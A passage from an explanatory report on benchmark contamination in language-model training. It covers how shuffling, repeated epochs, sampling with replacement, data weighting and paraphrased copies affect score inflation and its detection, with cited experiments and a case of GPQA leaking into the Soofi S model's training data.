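| None | 41.8 | 19.4 |
| Test set, whole | 53.4 | 52.1 |
| Test set, scattered | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Other questions from the benchmark, whole | 52.4 | 44.2 |
| Other questions from the benchmark, scattered | 51.9 | 42.9 |

Scattering the rows lowered the score by 0.6 points on SQuAD and 1.2 points on CBT. With only three runs per version, differences this small could be due to chance. About 95% of the gain over the model with no added text remained.

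Much of that gain, however, came from learning the format and type of material, which doesn't require seeing the answers and so isn't inflation. The last two rows of the table show this with control models, which received an equal number of questions from the same benchmark but none from the test. The controls made more than nine-tenths of the gain on SQuAD and about three-quarters on CBT, where a larger part depended on having seen the test.

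To see what scattering does to inflation, it is therefore better to subtract the matching control:

| Advantage of the test set over other questions | SQuAD | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Scattered | 0.9 points | 8.0 points |

By this measure, scattering did not reduce inflation. The comparison is imprecise because each figure combines the random variation of two sets of runs, so a two-point effect on CBT could easily go unnoticed.

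A second measure, F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference. On SQuAD, F1 also showed no effect of scattering, but on CBT the advantage over the control was 8.9 points for the whole test set and 5.2 points for the scattered one. Part of this drop comes from the control, whose F1 score rose with scattering while its exact-match score fell. That inconsistency suggests noise, but scattering may still have a modest benefit.

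The same researchers also tested three summarisation benchmarks, measuring how closely a model's summaries matched the reference summaries. Whole and scattered test sets gave nearly the same results, and in most cases both were close to the controls.

Several features of this experiment limit how far its results generalise. The model is small by current standards, and larger models memorise more. It was trained on the test material at the end of pretraining, when contamination tends to have the most effect, whereas a real leak usually lies somewhere among trillions of tokens. The later fine-tuning may have reduced differences between the versions. GPT-2's original training data is not public, so it might already have included some of the test material.

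The design also tests the effect of scattering more than the effect of canonical order. The three runs used different random shuffles of the data, so they mainly compare test rows kept together with test rows separated by web text.

### Later experiments with scattered rows

Later studies, most of them with larger models, inserted test questions during pretraining itself. They did not repeat the comparison between whole and scattered test sets, but they show that inflation can be large when the model has no order to learn.

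In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues placed each test question between two unrelated documents and inserted at most one text per training sequence. Accuracy still rose on several benchmarks. Bordt and Pawelczyk also scattered their planted questions, as did Schaeffer and colleagues, so the large gains described earlier did not depend on the original order either.

Kocyigit and colleagues come closest to comparing arrangements. They found that spread-out copies raised the final score more than a single burst did. The timing changed along with the arrangement, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of order, but it gives no sign that scattering copies lowers scores.

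Their other results suggest that this is because the model benefits from the link between a question and its answer, which a shuffle of whole rows leaves intact. Each row of the test contains a sentence to translate and its translation, which serve as the question and answer. Training on both together, in the format of the test, raised the 8-billion-weight model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points. Training on only the sentences or only the translations produced small and inconsistent gains.

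### Similar inflation with less evidence

If these results hold for larger models, shuffling removes evidence of what caused the inflation but leaves most of the inflation. A rough comparison of two experiments with models of similar size shows how this could happen. The order test gave overwhelming evidence for sets with ten copies in 20.2 billion tokens, or about 0.5 copies per billion. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured a 19-point gain from questions with about 0.7 copies per billion. The test would probably have detected those questions if they had been in canonical order, but because they were spread out, it would have had only a 5% chance of flagging them, which is its false-alarm rate.

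The loss matters because auditors still use the method. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applied it to open models, and the 2026 medical audit mentioned above uses the permutation version. A positive result is good evidence of contamination if the dataset is exchangeable, but if a developer shuffles individual questions, a negative result cannot distinguish a clean model from one that trained on the whole test in random order.

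The loss is limited, however, because the order test requires log-probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Samuel and colleagues could run it on Llama 3 but not on GPT-4 or Claude 3. The test also requires an exchangeable dataset, and many benchmarks aren't exchangeable. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test had flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them.

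Other evidence survives shuffling. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a method that uses the order of the answer options within a question, which stays the same when whole rows move. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately add some test questions to the training data and use them to estimate how much leaks have raised a score. Developers can also search their own training data, where shuffled questions are as easy to find as ordered ones.

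A developer who shuffles the data should not cite a negative order test as evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Developers still need to shuffle for other reasons.

### When order could affect a score

The order probably matters little. In a typical evaluation, a program gives the model one question at a time, each in a new prompt, and the score is the share it answers correctly. Changing the order of the questions therefore changes neither the prompts nor the score. A model may have learned that a question about trains follows a question about pens, but that doesn't help if the question about pens is not in the prompt.

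The argument fails when a prompt contains several rows. Some evaluations put a few solved examples before each question. These normally come from a separate part of the benchmark, but a program might take them from the preceding rows of the test file. Other evaluations put several questions in one prompt to save computation. A model trained on the file in canonical order would then see a familiar sequence, which could make the next answer easier to recall. Shuffling either the training data or the evaluation questions would remove that advantage. Comparing scores on prompts in canonical and random order would show how large the effect is.

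Order might also help a model recognise which test it is taking. Several rows in their published sequence identify a benchmark more reliably than one row does, and a model that recognises a benchmark might behave differently. This could matter in long sessions where a model works through many tasks without a reset. In most evaluations, though, the wording and layout of a single row are already strong clues. The planted rows in the MATH experiment, for example, used the same "Problem" and "Solution" labels as a common evaluation program, and shuffling did not remove them.

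Shuffling is most likely to lower a score when a question and its answer are separate rows. Translation tests, for example, often come as two files, one of original sentences and one of translations. Kocyigit and colleagues found less inflation when the two halves of a pair were in different batches than when they were in the same batch. Both arrangements inflated scores less than a single row containing the whole pair, but more than the translations alone did. So the models, especially the larger one, could still make some use of a question and an answer seen at different times.

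## What do repeated passes and sampling with replacement do?

Repeated passes reintroduce the repetition that deduplication removed. If a developer deduplicates a collection perfectly and then trains on it for ten epochs, the model still sees a leaked test question ten times. Sampling with replacement gives the same average number of exposures but distributes them unevenly, so the model may see one question five times and never see another. Developers also repeat some sources much more than others, and the most repeated sources are often those that resemble tests.

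### Counting exposures

Suppose m copies of a row survive deduplication and the developer trains for K epochs. If each epoch uses every row exactly once, then

exposure count = m × K.

A model sees a question ten times whether it trains for ten epochs on data with one copy or for one epoch on data with ten copies. Reshuffling between epochs changes a row's neighbours but not how many times the model sees it. If the number of epochs is not a whole number, the model sees some rows once more than others. After 1.5 epochs, for example, it has seen half the rows twice and the other half once.

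The amount of other text matters too, as the planted-question experiments showed. The table compares three runs of equal length.

| Run of 1 trillion tokens | Different tokens in the data | Exposures to the question | Exposures per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch, one copy | 1 trillion | 1 | 0.001 |
| One epoch, ten copies | About 1 trillion | 10 | 0.01 |
| Ten epochs, one copy | 100 billion | 10 | 0.01 |

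The runs with ten exposures have the same density but differ in the text between exposures. That text is new to the model when the ten copies are in one epoch, but over ten epochs the model has already trained on most of it, which may slow forgetting.

Extra passes can complicate a comparison between models trained on original and deduplicated data. Biderman and colleagues applied the 32-token recall test described earlier to two sets of Pythia models, one trained on the original Pile and the other trained for 1.5 epochs on a deduplicated copy. The original 12-billion-weight model memorised 1.62% of its training sequences. The deduplicated models memorised only slightly less of theirs, and Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half epoch may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

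That can be only part of the explanation. A text with 100 copies in the original data would drop from about 100 exposures to one or two, so the extra half epoch restores almost none of the lost exposures. It matters more for text that originally had only one copy, because average exposure to that text rises from 1 to 1.5. Missed duplicates and highly predictable text could also have kept the figures close together. Testing checkpoints from the end of the first epoch would help separate these effects.

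### The uneven counts from sampling with replacement

In sampling with replacement, the program draws every training row at random from the whole dataset, whether or not it has drawn that row before. If the dataset has N rows and the program makes T draws, a row with m copies comes up λ = mT/N times on average. For a large dataset, the chance that it comes up exactly k times is close to the Poisson formula:

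P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If the program draws as many times as there are rows, λ is 1 for a row with one copy, so the chance of never drawing that row is e^(−1), or about 37%. The table applies the formula to a test with 1,000 questions, each with one copy in the dataset.

| Times the model sees a question | Questions, mean of 1 | Questions, mean of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 368 | 18 |
| Once | 368 | 73 |
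| Twice | 184 | 147 |
| Three to seven times | 80 | 711 |
| Eight times or more | Almost none | 51 |

Without replacement, the model would see all 1,000 questions exactly once in one epoch and exactly four times in four.

Whether this unevenness raises or lowers the test score depends on how much each additional exposure adds. In one experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the first four copies of a question raised the accuracy of a 774-million-parameter model by 15.6 points, and the next eight raised it by another 16.5. Each of the first four therefore added about twice as much on average as each later one. When returns diminish like this, questions the model sees less often than average lose more than the others gain. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives an average gain of about 14.2 points if the number of exposures per question follows a Poisson distribution with a mean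 of four, compared with 15.6 if the model sees every question exactly four times.

The opposite happens when a model needs many exposures before its answers improve. If it needed eight, four regular epochs would have no effect, but sampling with replacement would show the model about 51 of the 1,000 questions at least eight times. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the mean number of exposures grows. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so at a mean of 100 most questions get between 90 and 110 exposures.

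Uneven counts also make contamination harder to measure. Suppose a researcher finds all 1,000 test questions in the dataset and labels them as contaminated. If each question is drawn once on average, the model has trained on only 632 of them. If training raised accuracy on those by 5 points, the average gain over the whole test would be 3.2 points, and the researcher would underestimate the effect of training on a question. A detection method that tests one question at a time would also seem to fail on the 368 questions the model had never seen.

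A developer who records every draw can use the 368 unseen questions as a randomly chosen control group, because chance alone determines which questions the model sees. However, at accuracies near 50%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the developer could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

The number of times a document appears can be random even when a program goes through the dataset only once. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for choosing how often each document should appear in the final data. If a document has c copies and the target is t, the program gives each copy t chances of inclusion, each with probability 1/c. This produces t copies on average. A document with one copy gets exactly the target number, but one with 100 copies and a target of four gets a nearly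 Poisson count. About 2% of such documents would be missing from the final data, while others would appear eight times or more.

### Weighted mixtures

Developers usually combine several sources and decide what share of training each should have. If a source contains S tokens and receives a share w of a run of T tokens, the model passes over it

wT / S

times on average. A source with 2 billion tokens that receives 1% of a trillion-token run supplies 10 billion training tokens, so the model goes through it five times. It may meanwhile see only part of a large web collection.

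The data for *Olmo 3* has this pattern. The average number of passes over each source is the number of tokens from that source in the main training mix divided by the number available.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
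| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |
| Other web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |

A model trained on this mix would see a question from the mathematical pages four or five times, even if deduplication had left only one copy. High-quality web pages are also deliberately repeated more often than the average for web pages suggests. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng et al., 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 team limited repetition to between four and seven passes, while the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 used up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a scheme modelled on Olmo 3's, with a separate repeat rate for each of 20 quality levels.

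*K2-V2* instead based repetition on how many duplicates a web document had before deduplication. It gave a weight of 3 to documents with up to five duplicates, 5 to those with up to 100, 8 to those with up to 1,000, and 10 to those with more. If a forum page containing a test question has 40 near-identical copies, deduplication reduces them to one, and the weighting then raises that to five. This is still far fewer than 40, but a developer who looked only at the deduplicated collection would underestimate the exposure fivefold.

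Other developers deduplicate only partially. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes this as common, because it lets documents that appear often on the web keep some of their extra weight in training. The xGen-small pipeline keeps several near-duplicates from each cluster.

Developers have good reason to repeat selected data. An automatic quality filter selected DCLM-baseline from RefinedWeb, a collection ten times as large. Fang and colleagues got better results from ten epochs on DCLM-baseline than from one epoch on RefinedWeb, provided that they increased weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights towards zero. A leaked question that passed the filter would therefore appear ten times in the better-performing run and once in the other.

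Even that could be an undercount, because DCLM-baseline still contains duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version and 83% of another built from 20 times as many web-crawl files. In the formula above, m can exceed 1 for many rows even before the developer chooses K.

### Why test questions collect in repeated sources

Developers look for clear explanations, worked problems and educational text, all of which resemble test questions. The report on the French-English model family *Gaperon* (2025) includes an experiment on this. Its developers hid 35 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents, then had four quality classifiers (programs that score documents for selection) rank the whole collection.

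The classifier used for DCLM-baseline ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. Its developers trained it to distinguish instruction data and popular Reddit explanations from ordinary web text, so short questions with direct answers score highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5% and trains for as long as before, the model sees each of these questions about 20 times as often. Gaperon's own classifier, designed to judge general writing quality, did not favour test questions in this way.

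The experiment used few questions and presented each as a separate document. Most leaked questions are probably parts of longer pages, which a classifier might rank lower because of the surrounding text. But real models' training data fits the same pattern. The Gaperon paper reports exact matches for about 24% of MMLU questions in the data for OLMo 2, which the DCLM classifier had filtered, and for 1% in the data for OLMo 1. Some matches were too generic to indicate a leak, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two collections also differed in other ways.

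They also counted repeats for HellaSwag, which takes some of its material from the instructional website WikiHow. About 19% of the WikiHow questions had an exact match in OLMo 2's data, and those questions appeared a median of 12 times. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights scored 4.3 points higher on them than on WikiHow questions overall. Several other models also did better on them, by up to 2.6 points, so some of the difference probably comes from the questions being easier or from leaks into those models' data.

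Text in question-and-answer form often enters training late. The Olmo 3 developers left it out of the main pretraining stage, partly because it has a disproportionate effect on evaluation results, and added it in later stages. A leaked question in that material appears near the end of training, so the model has little further training in which to forget it.

Fine-tuning can involve even more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that many epochs on 200 worked examples gave better results than one epoch on larger sets, with the same number of weight updates. Its reasoning benchmarks included AIME and GPQA. If a question from either test were among the 200 examples, the model would train on it in every epoch. By comparison, the Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned for two epochs on more than 2 million examples.

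### How many epochs improve a model

Early research gave developers reason to avoid repeating data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small set of text many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million weights performed only about as well as one half its size.

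The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, at about the point where the model had memorised the repeated text. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set very many times did little damage. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the text used up much of the model's capacity. The model also became disproportionately worse at copying passages from its prompt, which learning from examples depends on.

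Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models and training lengths set by the Chinchilla guideline. They again took 10% of the tokens from repeated documents. The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for a model with 34 million weights and 155 for one with 344 million. In the larger model, the damage was equal to wasting about a third of the computation.

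A leaked test would rarely cause such visible damage. Suppose the larger model's training data contained 155 copies of a test with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each. The copies would make up about 0.2% of the model's 6.9 billion training tokens, far below the 10% in the experiment. Developers therefore can't rely on a drop in general performance to detect a leak.

Repeating a whole dataset a few times is much less harmful. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) established a widely used rule of thumb that up to about four epochs are nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, and that further repeats help less and less. In the paper's formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never make the model worse.

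Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they can. They trained hundreds of models and added a penalty for repetition to the usual formula for a model's loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N / U,

where R is the number of epochs after the first, N is the number of weights, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the results. Repetition therefore costs more in a larger model or with a smaller dataset. A more detailed version fitted better and showed that each additional epoch does more harm than the one before.

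*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) estimated the value of repeated text by comparing models trained on repeated data with models trained on new text. A token in a second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 tokens per weight. When every model trained on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about four for one with 2 billion.

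The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong compared seven sources and found that more predictable text, such as program code, could be used for fewer epochs before performance declined. After 16 epochs, performance on code was clearly worse than at its best, while performance on books had not declined.

All these studies judge repetition by how well a model predicts text outside its training data. By that measure, four epochs on the same text are almost as good as training on new text. But if a test question has leaked into the training data, four epochs also give the model four chances to memorise the answer. A developer who follows the four-epoch rule may therefore improve the model's general performance while further inflating its score on the leaked test.

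### Repeats that are far apart

When training runs in whole epochs, a model usually processes a lot of other text between two exposures to the same row. The evidence suggests that a finished model retains these spaced repeats better than repeats in quick succession, so the gaps probably don't make repetition less harmful by letting the model forget each exposure before the next.

Chai and Xiong make the most direct comparison. They divided 1 billion tokens into shards and trained models on them in different orders, with the same number of exposures. In the spaced order, the model went through all the shards before starting again. In the consecutive order, it trained on one shard several times in a row before moving to the next.

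Finished models predicted their training text better than unseen text when the repeats were far apart, but consecutive repetition almost eliminated this advantage. By this measure, the model retained more of its training text with spaced repetition. Consecutive repetition also made the model much worse at predicting unseen text, so the two versions differed in more than how much they retained. Changing the order of the shards in each epoch made almost no difference to how well the model predicted unseen text.

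Bordt and colleagues grouped planted test questions by whether their copies came, on average, near the beginning, middle or end of training. Accuracy rose most for the middle group, which they attribute to copies being spread evenly over the run. The grouping is imprecise, since a question whose copies all came close together in the middle would also fall in this group. But the result agrees with the translation experiments described earlier.

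It is less clear how long a trace of one exposure lasts. Zuo and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repeats, then compared its loss on text from different points in training with its loss on unseen text. The model's advantage on training text had largely disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. In a run as long as Olmo 3's, a question from the mathematical pages would come up only about once every 1.3 trillion tokens, so a model this small would lose most of the trace long before seeing the question again.

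Larger models seem to forget more slowly. When Bordt and colleagues added test questions to the training data of partly trained OLMo models, the model with 7 billion weights needed about six times as much further text to forget them as the one with 1 billion, which is close to the ratio of their sizes. If forgetting time grows in proportion to size, the range that Zuo and colleagues found would become roughly 0.3 to 1.6 trillion tokens for a model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3 model. Some trace of one pass might then survive until the next. This is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from a very small model to one 320 times larger.

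Sampling with replacement makes the gaps between a row's repeats less regular. If a program reshuffles the data between two epochs, a row's second exposure has about a 0.5% chance of coming within a tenth of an epoch of the first. With replacement, the chance of a repeat within that distance is nearly 10%. But a tenth of a trillion-token epoch is still 100 billion tokens, so very close repeats would be rare with either method.

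A schedule can also time repeats deliberately. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a method from flashcard software to continued pretraining, so that a model returns to examples it is starting to forget. The model retained older knowledge better than one that received only new material. If the schedule repeated a leaked question, the model would be less likely to forget it.

Repeated passes also slow forgetting because the model trains on less new text. Bordt and colleagues added test questions to the training data for a limited period, then continued training without them. When the later text was new, the model eventually lost its whole advantage on those questions. When they cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage shrank but never disappeared. Real datasets are much larger, so the effect of a few epochs is probably weaker. Still, the result is a reason to expect a model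 to remember more of a question after ten epochs over a small dataset than after training on ten copies scattered through new text.

Stronger weight decay may counteract some of this. Bordt and colleagues found that it made models forget test questions faster, and Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times its standard value reduced their repetition penalty by about 70%. Developers who repeat data heavily may therefore already use a setting that speeds up forgetting. It is uncertain how much this lowers an inflated score when the same question returns in every epoch.

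## Which altered copies escape deduplication?

Almost any change to the wording of a short test question gets it past the deduplication methods described so far. Exact matching ignores differences in capitals and spacing, and MinHash can still match long texts after light edits, but neither detects a paraphrase or a translation. Training on these copies can still raise a model's score. In one experiment, a model trained on reworded mathematics questions answered 95% of the originals correctly.

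### One question changed in five ways

Suppose a multiple-choice test contains the question "A box holds 12 pens. How many pens are in 7 boxes?" with the options 19, 74, 84 and 94, labelled A to D. The table shows five altered copies and their Jaccard similarity s to the original, calculated from five-word shingles. The calculation uses the question and options in the first row, and only the question in the others.

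| Change | Altered copy | s | What would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and answer order | Same question, with the options in the order 84, 19, 94, 74 | 0.39 | Hashing the question without its options |
| A few words | "items" replaces the second "pens" | 0.23 | Edit similarity, if the program compares the pair |
| Full paraphrase | "Each carton contains a dozen pens. What do seven cartons hold?" | 0 | A comparison of meaning |
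| Translation | "Eine Schachtel enthält 12 Stifte. Wie viele Stifte sind in 7 Schachteln?" | 0 | A comparison of meaning across languages |
| New numbers | "A box holds 30 pens. How many pens are in 4 boxes?" | 0.14 | Replacing all numbers with 0 before comparing |

Reordering the answer options changes the hash and seven of the 16 shingles, so FineWeb's MinHash settings would flag the two copies as duplicates less than 1% of the time. Hashing only the question catches these copies in a structured dataset, but on a web page the program would first have to find where the question ends.

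The paraphrase has no five-word run in common with the original, and it even spells out the numbers. To match the two, a program can use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure for two vectors u and v is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Different questions on the same topic also get similar vectors, so a person or a language model has to judge the closest pairs. For the translation, the embedding model must also have learned both languages. FineWeb2's pipeline would never compare the English and German versions at all, because it deduplicates one language at a time.

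The copy with new numbers differs from the original in two of its 12 words. Its edit similarity is 0.83, above the threshold of 0.8 that Lee and colleagues used. By this measure it is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, although its answer is 120 and the paraphrase keeps the original answer, 84. A model gains nothing on the test by memorising "120", but it can solve the original if it learns the method from this copy.

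### Training on reworded tests

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed early on how much altered copies can raise a score. They had a strong language model reword each test question, and try again whenever the new version still shared an n-gram (a run of words or characters of a set length) with the original. They also translated questions into Chinese, and Python programs into other programming languages.

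They then trained models on the altered tests and evaluated them on the originals. The table shows the accuracy of the models with 13 billion weights: Llama 2 on MMLU and GSM8K, and CodeLlama on the programming test HumanEval.

| Test | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions reworded, options unchanged | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| MMLU | Questions and options reworded | 54.8% | 85.9% |
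| MMLU | Questions in Chinese, options unchanged | 54.8% | 93.7% |
| MMLU | Questions and options in Chinese | 54.8% | 80.9% |
| GSM8K | Questions reworded | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | Programs rewritten in Python | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval | Programs translated into C | 36.0% | 48.2% |

On MMLU, scores rose more when the options kept their original wording, so part of the gain probably came from recognising the text of the right option. But the models also scored above 80% when both the question and the options had changed.

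These conditions are extreme, with the models training on the altered MMLU test for 16 epochs. The results show that a filter can miss copies that greatly change a score, but not how much a single reworded question would matter among trillions of tokens. Yang and colleagues also gave the original models five solved examples with each MMLU and GSM8K question and the retrained models none, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

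Altered copies also occur in real training data. Yang and colleagues found that samples of widely used training collections overlapped with 8–18% of HumanEval. They also found reworded HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, which GPT-3.5 generated. A developer who trains on another model's output may therefore include reworded test questions in the training data.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

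The most extensive search so far is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training row as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the row is enough to solve the question. This includes rows that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea. They call training on such rows soft contamination.

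One example comes from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the reference solution stores the remaining items in a stack. A row in Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same thing by calling itself. The two programs share little code, so there is almost nothing for text matching to detect.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used embeddings to compare this text with questions from four benchmarks. For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took candidates from the 0.1% of rows most similar to each question. One language model judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs the first had accepted.

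The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the most similar row would have found one for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The search found none for MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require several steps of reasoning. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this error.

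The CodeForces figure is sensitive to false alarms, because a problem counts as contaminated if the judge accepts any one of 100 candidates. If the judges wrongly accepted 1.4% of pairs, that alone would produce a figure of 76%. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, and the second was added to remove such errors. The true figure could also be higher, because the judge missed up to 30% of one type of genuine duplicate and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

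Some of these duplicates were probably not copied from the test. An earlier draft, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), points out that people can invent similar problems independently. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so many programmers will have written about it without seeing MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran their confirmed duplicates through published decontamination pipelines and standard matching methods. The best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and none removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. A combination of MinHash and 13-word overlap removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and 0% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

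### Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of half of each benchmark. They then tested it on the originals of that half (the "seen" questions) and on the other half ("unseen"). Each training question came with a worked solution written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. As a control for each benchmark, they chose a different test in a related field to check whether the model had improved more generally.

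| Benchmark and training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, most heavily altered copies | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
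| MBPP, altered copies | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on altered copies of MuSR raised accuracy on the benchmark by up to 22 points, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark, including questions it has not trained on, but not on related tests.

The MuSR gain can't come from memorising particular questions, because it was as large on the unseen half as on the seen half. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of puzzle, perhaps largely from Claude's worked solutions. If MuSR is meant to measure general reasoning, a gain confined to MuSR is misleading.

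The flat control score is weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR. The control was TrueDetective, a set of detective stories so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A modest improvement in reasoning might not raise that score. On MBPP, where the control was HumanEval, altered copies raised the control score by almost 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

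Fine-tuning on the training rows most similar to MuSR questions, none of them duplicates, barely changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topic similarity does not explain the gains. But the most similar rows had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR problem. A stricter comparison would use new puzzles of the same type, with solutions by the same teacher.

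ZebraLogic shows that altered copies do not always help. Paraphrasing alone had almost no effect, and combining it with shuffling and substitution lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training rows duplicate any given MBPP task. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replacing 500 of them with four altered copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten epochs, three models did better on the unseen questions than models trained only on the ordinary examples:

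- Olmo 3 7B: 11.4 points
- Qwen3 8B: 9.9 points
- Qwen3.5 9B: 11.4 points

For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the uncontaminated model got worse between the fifth and tenth epochs. The dose is also realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, whose tasks are common exercises, since the search found a natural rate of zero for MuSR. Each question had only four copies in 10,000 rows, but MuSR problems made up 5% of the data, and ten epochs exposed the model to each seen question 40 times. This concentration may explain why contamination helped on unseen questions here, while Bordt and Pawelczyk found no such benefit from questions scattered through pretraining.

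### Memories assembled from partial copies

A model can also learn a test question from rows that each contain only part of it. Suppose one row contains "A box holds 12 pens", another asks "How many pens are in 7 boxes?" about boxes of a different size, and a third lists 12 × 7 = 84. With enough overlapping rows like these, a model might produce the complete test question and answer without having trained on that test row.

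A language model can memorise a text by combining rows that only partly match it, which *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov et al., 2025) calls mosaic memory. Near-duplicates that survive deduplication therefore add to memorisation, and counting only exact copies underestimates the model's exposure to the text.

Altered copies also complicate the use of recitation as evidence that a model trained on a test question. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) showed that models can complete text that never appeared word for word in their training data, so a model that recites a question has not necessarily trained on that exact row. Recitation tests can also miss altered copies, since Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on variations of a test question will not complete the original wording.

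### GPQA in the training data of Soofi S

In July 2026, a German research consortium disclosed that it had trained its open model Soofi S on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*).

The GPQA questions were in QA-base, a dataset that was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. GPQA has no training portion, but its makers published all its questions as a single set, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program that built QA-base selected data by label, so it took the whole test, including GPQA-Diamond, the subset whose scores developers usually report.

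QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the annealing stage, roughly the last quarter of training, but the developers repeated it for ten epochs in each language. If the dataset held one English and one German paraphrase of each question, the model trained on every question about 20 times during this stage.

Nobody noticed the problem during training. Over the annealing stage, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points, and its score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0 points. Droste and colleagues conclude that slow inflation of this kind looks the same as real progress. Outsiders found the problem after the release by reading the published dataset.

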